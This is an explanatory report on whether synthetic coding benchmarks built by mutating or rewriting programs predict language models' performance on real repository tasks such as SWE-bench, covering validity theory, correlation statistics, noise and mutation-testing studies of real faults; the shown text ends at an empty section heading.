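# Do synthetic code-transformation benchmarks predict performance on real software tasks?

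## How benchmarks are made by altering programs, and what they are meant to predict

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks whose answers can be marked automatically. Researchers and AI companies run language models on it and report the share of tasks each model solves. The model usually works inside an agent, a program that lets it search files, edit them and run commands. Some benchmarks take their tasks from the recorded history of software projects. For others, the makers start from a working program and automatically plant a bug, delete a function, or rewrite the code so that it looks different but does the same thing. These automatic changes are called program transformations, and a benchmark made with them is called a synthetic benchmark.

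Synthetic benchmarks take little effort to make and can be very large. But hardly anyone needs a model that repairs planted bugs. The score is useful to the extent that it predicts how well the model will do the work people need done on real code bases, and that prediction has to be tested.

### One function, four alterations

An imaginary shop's website has a small function, written in Python, that averages a product's star ratings, which are whole numbers from 0 to 5. The function returns no average when there are too few ratings.

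```python
def average_rating(ratings, minimum=3):
    """Mean of the ratings, or None if there are fewer than `minimum`."""
    if len(ratings) < minimum:
        return None
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Suppose the shop has three tests for it, and all three pass. Ratings of 4, 5 and 3 should average 4.0; ratings of 0, 4 and 5 should average 3.0; and two ratings should give `None`.

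If `<` is changed to `<=`, a product with exactly three ratings no longer gets an average, and two of the three tests fail. The altered copy is called a mutant, a program with one small rule-based change that is meant to act as a bug. The task is to repair it, and a repair counts as correct if all three tests pass. Whatever decides correctness is called the oracle, and here, as in most coding benchmarks, the oracle is the test suite.

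Simple tools can make mutants in bulk. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that turns Python projects into repair tasks, parses each function into a syntax tree, checks that a given rule can apply (a function without loops has no loop to remove), changes the tree at random and converts it back into code. Its thirteen rules include swapping an operator, shifting a constant by one and reversing the two branches of a condition. The toolkit keeps only the candidates that break a test, which were 40.2% of the total, because a repair can't be graded if no test detects the change. Software engineers have long used operator changes of this kind to check test suites. *SCRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about small code changes, reports that its own set covers common operator slips but leaves out many kinds of real bug.

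A language model asked for a subtle bug might instead replace the last line with these two:

```python
    rated = [r for r in ratings if r]
    return sum(rated) / len(rated)
```

This change drops zero-star ratings because Python treats 0 as false, though it looks like a sensible way to skip blank entries. Ratings of 0, 4 and 5 now average 4.5, and one test fails. The repair task has the same form as before, but no single symbol is wrong, and the solver has to know what the function is for. Yang and colleagues prompt the model for a logical error that will break existing tests, and forbid syntax errors and comments that would reveal the bug. Of the resulting candidates, 56% broke a test. The mutant and the model's bug are both injected bugs, which are faults that someone deliberately put into working code.

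A cruder method is to delete a function's body, keep its name, inputs and description, and have the model write the body again. The new body can differ from the original as long as it passes the same tests. *Breakpoint* (Hariharan, Girit and colleagues, 2025) uses deletion tasks alongside model-written bugs. Deletion can also produce bugs. Yang and colleagues give the emptied function to a language model, ask it to implement the function correctly, and keep the 35% of attempts that break a test. These bugs are real in origin, because the model made them while trying to write correct code. BugPilot, a method that *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes, has an agent add a feature to a project and keeps whatever the agent breaks by accident. SWE-smith also includes bugs made by having a model undo, in the current code, a change that a person once contributed. Synthetic bugs therefore range from a flipped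 operator to something close to the return of an old human mistake.

The last alteration breaks nothing:

```python
def average_rating(ratings, minimum=3):
    """Mean of the ratings, or None if there are fewer than `minimum`."""
    count = len(ratings)
    if count >= minimum:
        total = 0
        for stars in ratings:
            total += stars
        return total / count
    return None
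```

This is a semantics-preserving transformation, meaning that the code looks different but behaves the same. It still passes all three tests. Common examples are renaming variables, inserting code that never runs and turning one kind of loop into another. Since there is no fault to repair, the benchmark's maker has to add a task. The maker can ask what the function returns for 0, 4 and 5, ask whether the two versions are equivalent, or plant a bug. *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) plants a bug in a Java project, rearranges the code around it, and reruns a test after each step to confirm that the bug still shows. The agent must then write its own test that exposes the bug. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents GeneBench, which rewrites short exercise functions much more heavily, adding threads and calls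 to outside libraries.

### Why researchers build them

Few real tasks come with working tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 changes that programmers had proposed to 12 popular Python projects, and kept 2,294 after filtering. SWE-smith produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's time. The $1,360 covered written bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks, and the collection is mainly used to train models. The 1,300 cases in WitnessGym cost more, roughly $16,500, and an agent had to build each one and confirm it by running it.

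A correct answer must exist, because the code passed its tests before anyone altered it. A newly planted bug also has no published fix that a model could have memorised.

The maker of a synthetic benchmark can also make its tasks harder, by damaging several related functions at once or by choosing a function on which much of the program depends. Qi and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often as the code around the bug was rearranged more deeply. A fixed collection of historical tasks can't be adjusted this way, and models soon solve most of it. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

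*SWE-Future* (2026), however, warns that fully synthetic tasks can fail to reflect what a particular project needed at a particular time, as in our example, where nobody had asked for the rating function to be fixed.

### The work they are meant to predict

A score's criterion is the outcome it is supposed to predict. For coding benchmarks, this is usually performance on tasks that involve a whole code base, or repository. SWE-bench set the standard format for these tasks. The model receives an issue, which is a bug report or feature request averaging 195 words, and the code base as it stood before the issue was addressed, which averages 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The model must then change the code to address the issue. The benchmark runs some tests that failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it, and others that passed both before and after, to check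 that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees these tests (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). It resolves an issue if all the tests pass, and its resolve rate is the share of issues it resolves.

The SWE-bench format has stayed in use longer than the original collection. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) lists nine coding benchmarks from the October 2026 reports on three leading models, and three of the nine are descended from SWE-bench.

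Such a task requires several things that repairing a mutant may not. The solver has to work from a report by someone who saw a symptom and may have misjudged its cause, whereas a mutant task can supply the failing tests. The solver also has to find the code that needs changing. An old result shows how much this can matter. Claude 2, a model from 2023, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench issues when a search tool chose the files, 4.8% when it was given the right files, and 5.9% when those files were cut down to the code around the lines to change. Finally, the solver often has to change code in more than one place. The human fixes in SWE-bench touch 1.7 files and three functions on average, while a mutant is confined to one function by construction.

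The same system can get very different scores on two debugging benchmarks. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran the same agent and model on short buggy Python functions and on SWE-bench. It repaired 87.7% of the functions and resolved 12.5% of the SWE-bench issues. Those scores are old, and today's models do far better on both.

A synthetic task can meet each of these demands. SWE-smith merges bugs from the same file or folder so that a repair has to change code in several places. It also uses a language model to write an issue report for a bug from the code change, a failing test and the error output. How closely the result resembles a real issue depends as much on how the bugs are combined and described as on the bugs themselves.

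### Three claims about a synthetic benchmark

People who defend a synthetic benchmark as realistic may mean any of three things:

1. Resemblance: its tasks look like real ones.
2. Equal difficulty: models solve about as many of its tasks as of real ones.
3. Same order: a model that beats another on it also beats the other on real tasks.

These claims rest on different evidence. To test resemblance, Qi and colleagues showed two language models unlabelled injected and historical bugs, and the models had trouble telling them apart. To measure difficulty, the SWE-smith team trained a model on human ratings to grade tasks from easy (1) to hard (9). Its ratings averaged 5.27 to 5.72 for SWE-smith tasks, depending on the kind of bug, and 5.01 for SWE-bench tasks. The team took this as a sign that SWE-smith allows "realistic and appropriately challenging evaluation", but similar difficulty doesn't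 show that the tasks are realistic. Chen and colleagues go even further beyond their evidence when they conclude from similar average repair rates that a GeneBench score can stand in for a real-world one.

It can't on that ground alone. The example below gives three invented models' resolve rates on real issues and their scores on two invented synthetic benchmarks, P and Q.

| Model | Real issues | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
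|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 98% |

P is exactly as hard as the real issues, with an average of 50% on both, and it ranks the models backwards. Anyone who chose a model by P would choose the worst. Q is much too easy and gets the order right. It even supports a formula: multiply the Q score by five, subtract 420, and the result is the real resolve rate. (The formula has a ceiling. A perfect score on Q forecasts 80%, so Q has nothing to say about models better than that.)

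A benchmark's resemblance to real bugs is not a reliable sign that it predicts performance on real tasks either. Suppose experts could not tell its planted bugs from historical ones, but each task names the faulty function. A model that is good at fixing bugs but bad at finding them will score higher than a model with the opposite strengths, and the ranking may reverse in a code base of 438,000 lines where the models have to find the bug themselves. If every model fixes all the bugs, the benchmark can't rank the models at all, however realistic the bugs are.

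To predict performance on real tasks, a synthetic benchmark must either rank models in the same order as those tasks do or have a stable formula that converts its scores into real-task scores. A formula is stable if it also holds for models that weren't used to fit it. The order is enough to choose between two models, but estimating what share of issues a new model will resolve requires the formula.

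Psychologists already had terms for these matters, which *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Predictive validity is how well a test's scores forecast the outcome it is meant to predict. Content validity is how fully the test's tasks cover the important parts of the ability in question. Convergent validity is how closely its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability. Representativeness, the resemblance of benchmark tasks to real ones in the respects that affect performance, belongs under content validity, and the same-order claim belongs under predictive validity. Equal difficulty isn't a kind of validity. Strictly, a test has predictive validity only if its scores come before the outcome. Researchers who run the same models on both benchmarks in the same month are measuring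 concurrent validity, and a forecast about next year's models needs more evidence than that.

Agreement with SWE-bench counts as prediction if resolving its issues is the outcome that matters, but only as convergence if SWE-bench is one more imperfect test of programming skill. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out that convergent validity presupposes an already validated test, and few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated. Agreement is also limited evidence because two tests can rank models similarly without having much in common. In their comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did.

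*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects, published between 2018 and 2024. In 47.5% of them, the makers had generated synthetic examples to enlarge the set. Only 31.2% of the articles included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

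## How strong a correlation would be needed

Researchers who run the same models on a synthetic benchmark and on real tasks usually report a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The ordinary correlation, written r, uses the scores themselves and equals 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's rho is the same calculation applied to the models' ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Of the two invented benchmarks above, Q has a correlation of 1 with the real issues by all three measures, and P has -1.

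Published correlations fall in between. How strong the correlation needs to be depends on whether the benchmark is used to choose between two models, forecast a resolve rate, or check that a recent training change helped.

### What a given correlation buys

Suppose the models' scores on both benchmarks follow a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional form of the bell curve. Someone takes two models at random and picks the one with the higher synthetic score. The chance that it is also the better one on real tasks is

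1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The gap between the two models on one benchmark correlates at r with their gap on the other, and the formula gives the chance that two such gaps have the same sign. Multiplying the chance of error by the 45 possible pairs gives the number of wrong pairs to expect in a ranking of ten models.

| Correlation (r) | Pairs in the right order | Wrong pairs among ten models | Typical forecast error |
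|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22.5 | 15.0 points |
| 0.5 | 67% | 15.0 | 13.0 points |
| 0.7 | 75% | 11.4 | 10.7 points |
| 0.9 | 86% | 6.5 | 6.5 points |
| 0.95 | 90% | 4.5 | 4.7 points |
| 0.99 | 95% | 2.0 | 2.1 points |

The last column shows the typical error in forecasting a new model's resolve rate from its benchmark score, assuming that real resolve rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About two thirds of models would then lie within 15 points of the average. Without a benchmark, the best forecast is the average, and the typical error is 15 points. A benchmark whose scores have correlation r with real resolve rates reduces that error to 15 × √(1 − r²) points.

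Forecasts improve slowly as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.7, a benchmark ranks three quarters of model pairs correctly but reduces forecast error by less than a third. Halving the error requires a correlation of 0.87. Even at 0.9, a forecast of 60% has a 95% interval of about 47% to 73%.

A weaker correlation can be enough for picking one model from a group. The best of ten models is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 23 points here. The model with the top synthetic score can be expected to have r times that advantage on real tasks, which is 16 points at a correlation of r = 0.7 and 21 at 0.9. Most wrong choices are between nearly equal models, so they lose few points.

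Near-equal models are a problem for anyone who has to tell them apart, though. The 86% in the table is an average over all pairs, close and distant. At a correlation of 0.9, a model that leads another by a full standard deviation on the synthetic benchmark is the better one on real tasks 93% of the time. With a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation, the figure is 56%. Developers judging a training change are usually in this position, since the model before and the model after may differ by a point or two. (The calculation treats them as unrelated models. Two versions of one model may share quirks that cancel out, which would make the comparison safer. It would be less safe if the change happened to suit the synthetic tasks in particular.)

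A benchmark can also forecast scores well and order models badly. In *EVALBUILDER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write small, cheap substitutes for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that people have screened for soundness. The agents wrote new tasks rather than altering existing programs. The agents could see the real results of seven models, and the researchers tested the substitutes on those seven and on three unseen models. The researchers measured ranking by Spearman's rho and by the share of model pairs in the right order, both overall and for pairs that included an unseen model. For the scores, they reported the average size of the error, the average signed error (bias), and the spread of the substitute's scores relative to the real ones.

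The substitute with the smallest error missed the real scores by 3 points on average, yet it ordered only 18 of 42 pairs of models correctly, fewer than the 21 expected by chance. This can happen when the models' real scores are close together, because a test that gives every model roughly the average score will then have a small error. Another substitute ordered 14 of 20 pairs correctly among the seven models its builder had seen, but only 3 of 22 pairs that included a model its builder had not seen. If a benchmark's makers tuned it on certain models, its correlation across those models is poor evidence of how well it will predict the scores of others.

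### Few models, noisy scores and a narrow field

The table applies when the true correlation is known. A published correlation is an estimate from a particular set of models and tasks, and it can be too high or too low.

Many studies test very few models, so their correlations have wide margins of error. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.83, across ten models, between a code-completion test and later results on SWE-bench Verified. Ronald Fisher's method, the usual way to find the margin of error, converts r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which here is 1.19. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, or 0.38 for ten. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.96. The interval for a rank correlation is slightly wider, roughly 0.4 to 0.96, so the benchmark might put anywhere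 from 63% to 91% of pairs of models in the right order. With fifty models, the same correlation would have an interval of 0.72 to 0.90.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) repeats earlier researchers' advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks. It uses fifteen, and estimates the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. Fifteen models are enough to tell strong agreement from none, but not to reliably tell a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.9. The effective number of models may also be smaller than the actual number, because models from the same family tend to have similar strengths. Desai and colleagues therefore resampled whole families rather than single models when calculating their margins of error.

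The choice of real tasks also adds uncertainty. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of changes to simulated bank contact centres. It compares its ranking of twelve models with their ranking on 33 real changes in organisations, and reports a rho of 0.92. Resampling the real changes gave a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.92. Leaving out two changes, both from one bank, lowered the correlation to 0.73.

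Noise in benchmark scores lowers the correlation between them. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between models rather than from chance, such as which tasks the benchmark includes. Researchers can expect to observe a correlation equal to the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.9, the synthetic benchmark's reliability is 0.8 and the real benchmark's is 0.9, they will see a correlation of about 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.76.

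Researchers who know the reliabilities can correct the correlation for noise by dividing, but they should correct only for noise in the real-task scores, which raises it from 0.76 to 0.80. Anyone who uses the synthetic benchmark has to work with its noisy scores, so correcting for that noise too would overstate how useful the benchmark is.

How noisy scores are depends on what they are used to rank. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine agent benchmarks, including a 50-issue version of SWE-bench Verified. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking specific model-agent combinations, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models regardless of agent. Adding more similar tasks, however many, would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because much of the uncertainty comes from testing only two or three agents.

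Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of nine agents it ran in. The correction for noise also assumes that chance affects the two benchmarks independently. If researchers run both benchmarks with the same agent, a model that happens to suit that agent scores higher on both, and the correlation comes out too high for a claim about models in general.

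The spread of the models matters as much as their number. When the standard deviation of their synthetic scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, a correlation of r becomes

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

because the forecast errors stay the same size while the differences between models get smaller. With r at 0.9 and u at 0.3, the result is 0.53, and the share of pairs in the right order falls from 86% to about 68%. A study that mixes models from 2023 with this year's could honestly report 0.9, and a company choosing among this year's best would get something closer to 0.53.

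The range of ability among the models tested affects a correlation, so a low one among closely matched models is weak evidence against a benchmark, and a high one across a very mixed field is weak evidence for it. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a library-cataloguing benchmark in which models sort machine-written documents by subject, genre and other categories. Model rankings on the subject and genre tasks had a correlation of 0.450 among the first nine models to finish, which were all small, and 0.815 across the full panel of 24. The subject ranking had a correlation of 0.765 with the ranking on real library records, but this fell to 0.655 when Bommarito removed three weak models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what AI services cost for their quality, finds that within a narrow band of ability, raw accuracy on one benchmark has a correlation of only 0.21 with a broader estimate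 of capability.

### Newer models are better at everything

Scores on benchmarks for different abilities are often correlated, partly because newer models tend to be better at everything, from repairing bugs to answering questions about law. A large, varied set of models and reliable scores would not remove this problem.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two underlying numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. When the researchers hid some scores and estimated them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. SWE-bench Verified was strongly correlated with AIME and MATH-500, two mathematics benchmarks. A mathematics exam could therefore meet a standard that required only a high correlation, even though it is not a realistic test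 of software maintenance.

Partial correlation is the standard way to take general ability out. It measures how far two scores still agree among models with the same value on some third measure, such as release date or an average over many benchmarks. Call the synthetic score x, the real score y and the third measure g. The partial correlation is

(r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

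Suppose the synthetic and real scores have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with general ability. The partial correlation between the synthetic and real scores, controlling for general ability, is then 0.0775/0.2775, or 0.28. General ability alone explains 72% of the variation in real scores, and adding the synthetic benchmark raises this to 74%. If the synthetic and real scores had a correlation of 0.9 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.64. A modest difference in the correlation between synthetic and real scores can therefore determine whether the benchmark is informative or nearly redundant.

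The answer depends on the third measure. If it is noisy, some of the effect of general ability remains in the result. If it is an average that includes several coding benchmarks, it removes part of the skill the researchers wanted to detect. Small samples are an even bigger problem here than before. With ten models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.28 runs from about -0.5 to 0.8.

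A simpler approach is to compare the benchmark with another predictor. *RehearsalBench* reports such a comparison. Its ranking identified the better forecaster of real changes in 89% of 66 model pairs, while the more expensive model was the better one in 67%. LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes, got 60% right, but it covered only 55 of the pairs and the researchers added it to the comparison afterwards. A synthetic coding benchmark would need to predict better than release date and a general score, since both are available without running anything new.

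Whether the rival explanations matter depends on the claim. A buyer who wants the better model doesn't care why a score predicts well, only whether a free score would predict as well. But if a researcher argues that skill at repairing planted bugs carries over to real issues, a correlation that disappears when general ability is held constant does not support the argument. Benchmarks may also agree because they share a format. Desai and colleagues found cases in which benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring method agreed more closely than benchmarks that test the same ability. A synthetic benchmark that uses the SWE-bench format and runs in the same agent shares a good deal with SWE-bench, whatever bugs it contains.

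### How closely two real benchmarks agree

A synthetic benchmark can't be expected to agree perfectly with a real one, because real benchmarks don't agree perfectly with one another. Part of the disagreement is noise. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for methods that learn from tables, includes a derivation in which disagreement between two independent benchmarks of equal size falls exponentially as they grow, at a rate that depends on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. The rest comes from differences between the tasks. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could come nearly last when the test used text completion instead.

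The fair comparison is between synthetic-to-real agreement and real-to-real agreement, using the same models for both. Bommarito made this comparison with 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. The two real collections were passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and catalogue records from university libraries.

| Rankings compared | Spearman's rho | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
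|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 | 88% |
| SHELF and library records | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 | 82% |
| Gutenberg and library records | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 92% |

(The last column is derived from the Kendall's tau values that Bommarito also gives.) By these figures, each real collection is a somewhat better guide to the other than the synthetic documents are. The intervals overlap, though, and Bommarito doesn't claim to have established a difference. Readers need the third row to judge whether 0.765 is disappointing or about as good as anyone could hope for.

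On the subject task, 21 of the models averaged 0.80 on the synthetic documents but only 0.43 on Gutenberg and 0.52 on the library records, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Someone could use SHELF to choose a model, but not to predict how often that model would assign a book the wrong subject.

A similar study of code would need two sets of real tasks from different projects. Splitting SWE-bench in half wouldn't be enough, because the halves would share projects and a format, and so would agree more closely than independently made benchmarks do. Both sets would also have to represent professional programming well, since agreement between two poor ones is an easy standard to meet.

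### Where the cut-offs come from

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rates benchmarks by their average agreement with others on the same subject. It calls an average above 0.7 high, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and anything lower low, but gives no reason for these cutoffs. The study tested 11 models on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, and included no coding benchmarks. Thirteen of the 15 reached 0.70. AIME 2024 had the lowest average, 0.52, but ranked first on the paper's combined measure of quality.

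A threshold of 0.7 also means different things for different correlation coefficients. *Benchmark²* applies it to Kendall's tau, where it means that 85% of pairs are in the same order. If scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.89. *The Price of Intelligence* applies it to rho, which makes it a weaker standard, with about 75% of pairs in the same order.

Some researchers set a required correlation before they had all their results. Bommarito required a rho of at least 0.6, with a 95% interval entirely above zero, on at least three of four kinds of subject task and against both real collections. All four passed, with correlations from 0.765 to 0.950. Bommarito set this rule after seeing the result for the first kind of task but before running the other three. *RehearsalBench* also required a rho of at least 0.6 and an interval above zero, among other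 conditions, and set these requirements before the benchmark was run.

Fixing the criterion in advance stops researchers from loosening it after they see the result, but doesn't show that the criterion was appropriate. At a rho of 0.6, the two rankings disagree on the order of nearly three pairs in ten, and an interval above zero rules out only the possibility that the rankings are unrelated.

The correlation needed depends on the decision the benchmark is meant to inform. A buyer choosing between two randomly selected models needs a correlation of 0.95 to be wrong only one time in ten. If the buyer is considering only this year's leading models, the correlation must be 0.95 among those models, and a study covering a wider range of models would have to find a higher one. A researcher who claims that a synthetic benchmark adds information must show that it predicts real performance better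 than the best freely available predictor.

### Ranks that the real benchmark can't settle

All of these cut-offs assume that the real benchmark ranks the models in a meaningful order, which may not be true at the top of SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues compared neighbouring entries among the top thirty on the public leaderboard as of July 30, 2026, where each entry is a combination of a model and an agent. They could not distinguish the two entries in any of the 29 pairs.

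They used McNemar's test, which considers only the issues that one entry resolved and the other didn't, and measures whether they favour one entry by more than chance would explain. The median pair had 61 such issues, and the entries' totals differed by one. With 61 such issues, an entry would need a lead of about 16, or three percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant. The top two entries had each resolved 396 issues, 378 of them the same ones.

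Failing to find a difference does not prove that two entries are equal, and entries further apart on the list were often distinguishable. The same test also worked well on all 2,294 issues of the original SWE-bench, where it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs among 24 entries that ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%. The leading entries on SWE-bench Verified are hard to separate because they have become so similar.

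Noise in SWE-bench Verified scores limits how strongly any measure can be expected to correlate with them among the top entries. Liu and colleagues estimate the benchmark's reliability at 0.994 across all 134 entries, but at only 0.475 across the top ten. By the formula for noisy scores, even a perfect measure of issue-resolving ability would have an expected correlation of about √0.475, or 0.69, with the top ten's scores, just below a 0.7 cut-off.

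A better test of a synthetic benchmark would count only the pairs of models that the real benchmark can separate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use a similar test for their estimated scores, which preserve 92.1% of pairwise rankings with a five-point margin on the true scores. A larger real benchmark would also help, but Liu and colleagues calculate that separating a typical pair of neighbouring models near the top of the ranking would take about 26,000 issues like the current ones. SWE-smith already has more synthetic tasks than that. A synthetic benchmark could therefore measure small differences between leading models quite precisely, but there would be too few real issues to check whether those differences carried over.

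### Raising one score to raise the other

Developers often use a benchmark to guide training by changing something, keeping the change if the score goes up, and repeating. Using a benchmark this way requires a stronger assumption than using it to choose among finished models. Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that they use in place of outcomes that take longer to observe, such as death.

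In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and some prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs did suppress. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Extra heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients, but suppressing them with these drugs increased deaths.

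The invented benchmark Q shows how the same thing could happen with code. Model B scored 94% on Q and resolved 50% of real issues, and the formula that fitted all three models forecasts 70% for a model that scores 98%. Suppose B's developer trains it on thousands of flipped operators until it scores 98%. If B has learned only to look for flipped operators, it will still resolve 50% of real issues. The correlation of 1 was correct for the original models, but none of them had been trained specifically for Q.

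In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a surrogate: once researchers know its value, knowing which treatment a patient received should not improve their forecast of the true outcome. For a benchmark, this would mean that two models with the same synthetic score do equally well on real tasks, however they were trained. Few measures in medicine fully meet this condition, and researchers often compare many trials instead to see whether the treatments that most improved the surrogate also most improved the true outcome. A developer who wants to use a synthetic score to guide training needs a similar record of many training changes, including unsuccessful ones, that shows how much each one raised or lowered scores on the synthetic benchmark and on real tasks.

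## Evidence from software testing: mutants, planted vulnerabilities and real faults

Software engineers were debating the use of planted bugs long before language models could repair bugs. They wanted to compare test suites and bug-finding tools by the number of real bugs each one catches, but nobody knows how many real bugs a program contains, so they planted bugs and counted how many of those were caught. By one estimate, about 19% of software-testing studies rely on mutants.

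Since the 1990s, researchers have checked whether planted bugs produce the same results as real ones when used to evaluate test suites and tools. Their studies are the oldest and largest body of evidence on the question. The studies don't evaluate language models, so they apply to them only by analogy, and all the real bugs they use were written by people.

### Mutation score and coupling

A test suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it catches. The table shows the results of running the shop's three tests on four mutants of the rating function and on the subtler bug that ignores zero-star ratings.

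| Change to the function | Test with 4, 5, 3 | Test with 0, 4, 5 | Test with two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `<=` | fails | fails | passes |
| `minimum=3` becomes `minimum=2` | passes | passes | fails |
| `/` becomes `*` | fails | fails | passes |
| `<` becomes `!=` | passes | passes | passes |
| Zero-star ratings ignored | passes | fails | passes |

The suite catches three of the four mutants, so its mutation score is 75%. Catching the fourth would take a test with four or more ratings.

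A bug is coupled to a mutant if the tests that catch the mutant also catch the bug. The zero-star bug isn't coupled to any of these mutants. For example, two tests catch the `<=` mutant, but one of them misses the bug. A programmer who kept only the first and last tests would still have a mutation score of 75%, but would miss the bug.

Where coupling does hold, a suite that catches the mutants will also catch bugs that nobody thought of planting.

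### 357 bugs in five Java programs

Early comparisons were small. Two teams studied the same C program of about 6,000 lines, with 38 real bugs, and came to opposite conclusions about whether mutants could stand in for them. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues assembled a much larger collection. A script searched the histories of five open-source Java programs for changes that programmers had marked as bug fixes, and found 1,179. The researchers kept a fix only if the program compiled, a test failed before the fix and passed after it, and they could separate the fix from unrelated edits. That left 357 bugs, in programs totalling 321,000 lines of code. Researchers have since also used the collection, called Defects4J, to test automatic repair tools.

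The team then made about 230,000 mutants of the code that the fixes had changed. The mutation rules replaced constants and operators, altered branch conditions and deleted statements.

For each bug, the researchers compared two versions of the developers' own test suite, identical except for one test that exposes the bug. If the bug is coupled to a mutant, the suite that exposes the bug should catch at least one more mutant. It did for 262 of the 357 bugs, or 73%.

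A new test can also catch more mutants just because it runs code that no other test runs, so the researchers measured code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. They had 480 pairs of suites because some bugs had several exposing tests. In the 222 pairs where the suite with the exposing test also had higher coverage, that suite had a higher mutation score 94% of the time and caught 28 more mutants on average. In the 258 pairs with equal coverage, the suite with the exposing test had a higher mutation score only 59% of the time and caught two more mutants on average. A bug can therefore count as coupled even if its exposing test catches only one or two additional mutants among thousands.

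The researchers examined the 95 bugs that were not coupled to any mutant. Stronger versions of the existing rules could have imitated 25 of them, and new rules another seven. They could not think of a workable rule for the other 63, about 17% of all the bugs. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm, and the fix modified or rewrote it. Another seven were fixed by removing code. Others were small but depended on particular values. In one, a programmer had tested whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, which fails when the product is too large for the computer to store.

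Just and colleagues also tested whether suites with higher mutation scores catch more real bugs, which is closer to how people use benchmarks. They used test-generating programs to write 35,141 suites. For 194 bugs, some suites caught the bug and others missed it. For 182 of these bugs, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. The correlation between mutation score and catching the bug was usually moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs it was higher than the correlation for code coverage.

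Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022), in *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults*, repeated the coupling analysis on 337 bugs from 15 projects in Defects4J 2.0.0, using two tools to make mutants. The full dataset contains 835 bugs from 17 projects, according to *A New Perspective on the Competent Programmer Hypothesis*. Of the 337 bugs, 80.7% were coupled to at least one mutant. But for every mutation rule they examined, fewer than 4% of the mutants it produced were coupled to a bug.

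Someone building a benchmark out of mutants needs both figures. Most real bugs have a mutant that behaves like them under test, but a mutant picked at random probably doesn't behave like any bug on record. (It may behave like one that isn't on record. Defects4J contains only bugs that somebody noticed, fixed and wrote a test for.)

### Does suite size explain the correlation?

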